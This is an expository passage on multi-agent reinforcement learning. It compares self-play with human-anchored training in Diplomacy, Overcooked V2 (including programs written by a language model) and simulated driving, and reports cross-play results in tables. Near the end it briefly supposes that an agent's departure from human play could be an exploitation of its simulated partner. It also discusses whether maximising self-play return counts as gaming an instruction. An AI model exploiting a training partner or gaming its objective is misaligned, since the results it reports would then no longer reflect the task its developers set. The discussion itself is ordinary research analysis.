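Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses strategy $x$ and the second uses $y$. The second player receives $-u(x,y)$. Suppose one training run finds the equilibrium $(x,y)$ and another finds $(x',y')$. In an equilibrium neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the first player can't raise $u$ and the second can't lower it. Applying this to both equilibria gives

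$$u(x,y)\le u(x,y')\le u(x',y')\le u(x',y)\le u(x,y).$$

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. A player from one run therefore does exactly as well against the opponent from the other run as against the opponent from its own run.

In a cooperative game, both players want $u$ to be high, so the first equilibrium implies only that $u(x,y')\le u(x,y)$, which puts no lower limit on a mixed pair's score. In the lever game, for example, players from pairs that settled on different levers earn nothing together.

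Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play could in principle solve a balanced two-player zero-sum game with enough computation, because an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average to anyone. In games that involve cooperation, however, even infinite computation doesn't guarantee good play with people. Their clearest example is that agents that developed a language through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

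The guarantee applies only to exact equilibria, which programs rarely reach in large games. It also protects a player from losing but doesn't ensure the biggest possible win over a weak opponent.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy allows a comparison under nearly the same rules. Players give simultaneous orders to their units on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, but a unit can support another player's attack, so temporary alliances are still possible.

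In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without using human games. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it played 26 games against top human players and took 87% of the available score, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. DORA's strategy was not close to an exact equilibrium, since an opponent trained specifically to beat it won about 86% of games, even when DORA used extra search during play. But the best human players, who could practise against DORA as much as they liked, didn't find a strategy like that opponent's.

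The seven-player game went differently. Each test put one agent among six copies of another, so equally good players would average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program based on human games. The human-initialized agent learned by much the same method as DORA, but started from networks trained on human games and kept using one of them to suggest moves during training:

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
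|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-initialized | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialized | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-initialized | 2.2% |

The two DORA runs are the closest parallel to cross-play in Hanabi. They used the same training method, but agents from each run still did badly when playing with agents from the other. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that an order to support an attack works only if it exactly matches the attack, so two allies must agree on which unit attacks and which supports. Either choice can become standard in a population, and an outsider who makes the other choice wastes both orders.

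The clash was less complete than in Hanabi. DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitates people, so DORA's skill could outweigh its unfamiliar habits. The format also puts any outsider at a disadvantage, because the other six players share the same expectations.

Bakhtin and colleagues found that even agents initialized from human games drifted away from human-compatible play during further self-play, as the Hanabi agents trained without a penalty did. They trained their own agent, Diplodocus, with a penalty for departing from human play throughout self-play. Their method extends piKL by drawing the penalty's weight from a range of values, and it models other players as staying closer to human play than the agent does.

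Diplodocus, an agent for the game Diplomacy, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one bot and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. Few studies in this field have tested agents with so many people. But Diplomacy players also compete, so a high rank doesn't show how much of the success came from cooperating well.

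### Overcooked, old and new

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and must divide the work without getting in each other's way. The game became a standard test after Carroll and colleagues used it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In the piKL3 paper, Hu and colleagues cite that work as early evidence that agents from ordinary multi-agent training don't collaborate well with people, and also for the method of training a best response to a clone of human players.

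Overcooked V2, from 2025, has kitchens designed to make coordination harder. Some require partners to settle on a convention during the game. Chirra and colleagues compare published results for ordinary self-play with programs written by language models, here Claude Fable 5.1:

| Kitchen | Self-play agents: own partner | Self-play agents: other runs | Fable's programs: own partner | Fable's programs: other runs |
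|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 200 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | 231 | 218 |

Self-play agents scored below zero with unfamiliar partners in four of the six kitchens. In four of the six, Fable's programs scored more with strangers than the self-play agents scored with their own partners, so a high score in those kitchens did not require incompatible habits. In the two Grounded Coordination kitchens, the self-play agents scored higher with their own partners than Fable's programs did with strangers. Private signals might give a real advantage there, or the programs might just be weaker.

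These tests involve no people. They show that separate runs of self-play clash in another game, and that separately written programs mostly don't.

### The same models with two objectives

The Overcooked comparison changes both the learning method and the objective. Chirra and colleagues came closer to isolating the objective in a separate experiment. They gave each language model the same software and two-hour budget as before, and varied only the objective and the rule for choosing the final program.

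In one version, the researchers told the model to "maximize only the expected self-play episode return" and kept whichever program scored highest with a copy of itself. In the other, they told it to maximize the return with independently written partners, and the model chose the program it predicted would do best. As in the Hanabi runs, it couldn't test its program with those partners, so any improvement had to come from reasoning about what an unfamiliar partner might do and from testing with a copy of the program or imitation partners it wrote itself.

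Averaged over the six kitchens, more capable models scored higher in self-play under the first objective, which targeted self-play, but the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores also grew, so they depended more on a familiar partner. Under the second objective, which targeted cross-play, more capable models scored higher in cross-play.

This is good evidence that the objective matters. It also fits the second reading of private signals, since a model told to maximize only self-play return is hardly gaming the instruction when it does so.

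The gap may grow partly because stronger models have more points to lose. A program that cooks little with a copy of itself can't lose many points when paired with a stranger. Comparing the share of the self-play score that each model lost would help separate this effect from a greater tendency to rely on private conventions. The selection rule also changed along with the instruction, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

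### Driving without human records

Driving may be a counterexample. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any human driving data. One policy controlled all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Without further training, it beat the best previous specialist programs on three driving benchmarks.

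On one of these, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. In a long simulation with only copies of itself on the road, all set to drive carefully, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

The second figure is a self-play score. The benchmarks are closer to cross-play, but the policy didn't drive among people there either, since rule-based programs controlled most of the other vehicles. In Waymax, these programs followed paths that people had driven but chose their own speeds. The results show that the policy copes with unfamiliar traffic, but they are weaker evidence of how it would negotiate with a human driver who is trying to guess what it will do.

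Cornelisse and colleagues set up a more direct comparison. Their agents earned 1 point for reaching a destination, lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and got nothing else. One group trained by self-play alone. The others also paid a penalty for departing from a clone of human drivers. In the tests, one agent drove among vehicles and pedestrians that repeated recorded human movements:

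| Training | Any collision in self-play | Any collision with human recordings | At-fault collision with human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| With 10 minutes of human driving | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| With 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| With 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds. The remaining collisions were also milder. About 23% of the collisions caused by the self-play agents changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for an agent trained with the penalty.

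Cornelisse and colleagues describe the conventions that self-play can produce as "effective but alien", but some of the difference in their results may have simpler causes. The self-play agents finished in 38 steps on average and the others in 64. Later rewards count for less in training, which gives an agent a reason to hurry, so its speed isn't an arbitrary choice between equally good conventions. The test also uses recorded drivers, who can't brake for the agent, so an agent that learned to expect others to make room would do badly even if real drivers would have made room.

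This failure is milder than the one in Hanabi. Self-play agents collided in 1.0% of scenarios with copies of themselves and in 2.7% with the recordings, whereas SAD agents in Hanabi lost most of their points with unfamiliar partners.

### What removed the ambiguity?

Which side of the road to use is a classic convention, since either works if everyone makes the same choice. Gigaflow's agents didn't have to invent this convention, because the map included each lane's direction and the reward favoured driving in that direction. Other terms rewarded staying near the centre of the lane and penalized reversing or crossing a stop line at a red light. The reward, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call minimalistic, has nine terms, several of which encode human traffic rules. The agents trained without human driving data, but they still received human knowledge through the map and the reward.

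Randomization made the agents depend on that information. Training used mirrored maps, which turn right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so a habit of always keeping right would have failed. This resembles other-play, except that all the cars in one world saw the same mirrored map.

The other cars also varied in size, handling and reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights and a few drove against the traffic. No driver could observe another's weights or destination. Up to 5% of drivers sometimes failed to notice other vehicles, and up to 10% braked suddenly for no reason. The aim was to train a defensive driver that could stay safe without anyone's cooperation. An agent can't rely on a private signal if the driver in front may not notice it.

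Driving is also an easier task for coordination than Hanabi. Drivers can see where other cars are and how fast they are moving, and can often avoid trouble by slowing down. A Hanabi player depends on a partner's hints, so ignoring what the partner means does much more harm.

Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce the Gigaflow approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and their results suggest that cars trained this way may not learn rules that the reward leaves out. They gave no reward for yielding at stop lines, then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, which reverses the human rule. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

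The cars had evidently learned to use something other than the stop line to decide who should go first. This is the nearest parallel in driving to a private convention, since it works among copies but could surprise a person who expects cars on the side road to wait. Sisask and colleagues didn't pair cars from separate training runs, so it's unclear whether each run would settle such encounters differently.

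Other behaviours were closer to human driving. The cars turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 tests. They yielded to 85% of pedestrians who were already crossing, usually by passing behind them, but stopped for only 39% of those waiting at the kerb.

The reproduction's two policies scored about 30 out of 100 on one CARLA benchmark, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on much less driving, so some missing rules might appear with more training. The stop-line rule might not, because the cars avoid a collision equally well whichever one waits. Sisask and colleagues point out that the original paper is inconsistent about whether training penalized running stop signs, so Gigaflow's good record at stop signs may not show that the rule emerged by itself.

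### Does staying close to people rule out new strategies?

A penalty for departing from human play could also prevent an agent from finding a better strategy. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that imitation losses, like the one in the earlier driving method HR-PPO, tie behaviour to recorded driving instead of letting self-play explore beyond it. Bakhtin and colleagues likewise present DORA as a way to explore equilibria "without being constrained to human priors".

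The form of the penalty partly determines how tight the constraint is. Cornelisse and colleagues' driving penalty has the same form as the one used for the Hanabi human proxies, which penalizes an agent only slightly for adding a rare move. The Diplodocus penalty grows as the move gets rarer. If an agent gives a move a 10% probability, the Diplodocus penalty before weighting is about 0.37 when people make that move one time in a thousand, and about 1.06 when they make it one time in a million. The driving penalty is about 0.10 in both cases.

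Agents with such penalties can outperform the play they learned from. Cornelisse and colleagues' agents drove much better than the clones that anchored them, and Diplodocus finished ahead of nearly all the people in its tournament. But these agents may have improved by making familiar moves more reliably.

Relying less on human play may have a drawback. Hu and colleagues report that as the weight on human play in piKL falls, the score keeps rising but the agent predicts human moves less accurately. However, a move that departs from human play could be a discovery, a private signal or an exploitation of the simulated partner, and prediction accuracy doesn't show which. Realism measures in driving have the same problem because they count any departure from the recordings as an error, even a safer one.

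The two versions of Diplomacy suggest that an unfamiliar strategy is a bigger problem with allies than against a single opponent. An agent facing one opponent can benefit from a strategy nobody has seen before, and surprise may even help, but allies have to be able to recognise or learn the strategy. None of these experiments had people play a long series of games with an anchored agent and an unanchored one to see which partnership ended up stronger. That comparison would directly test whether anchoring gives up something people could use.
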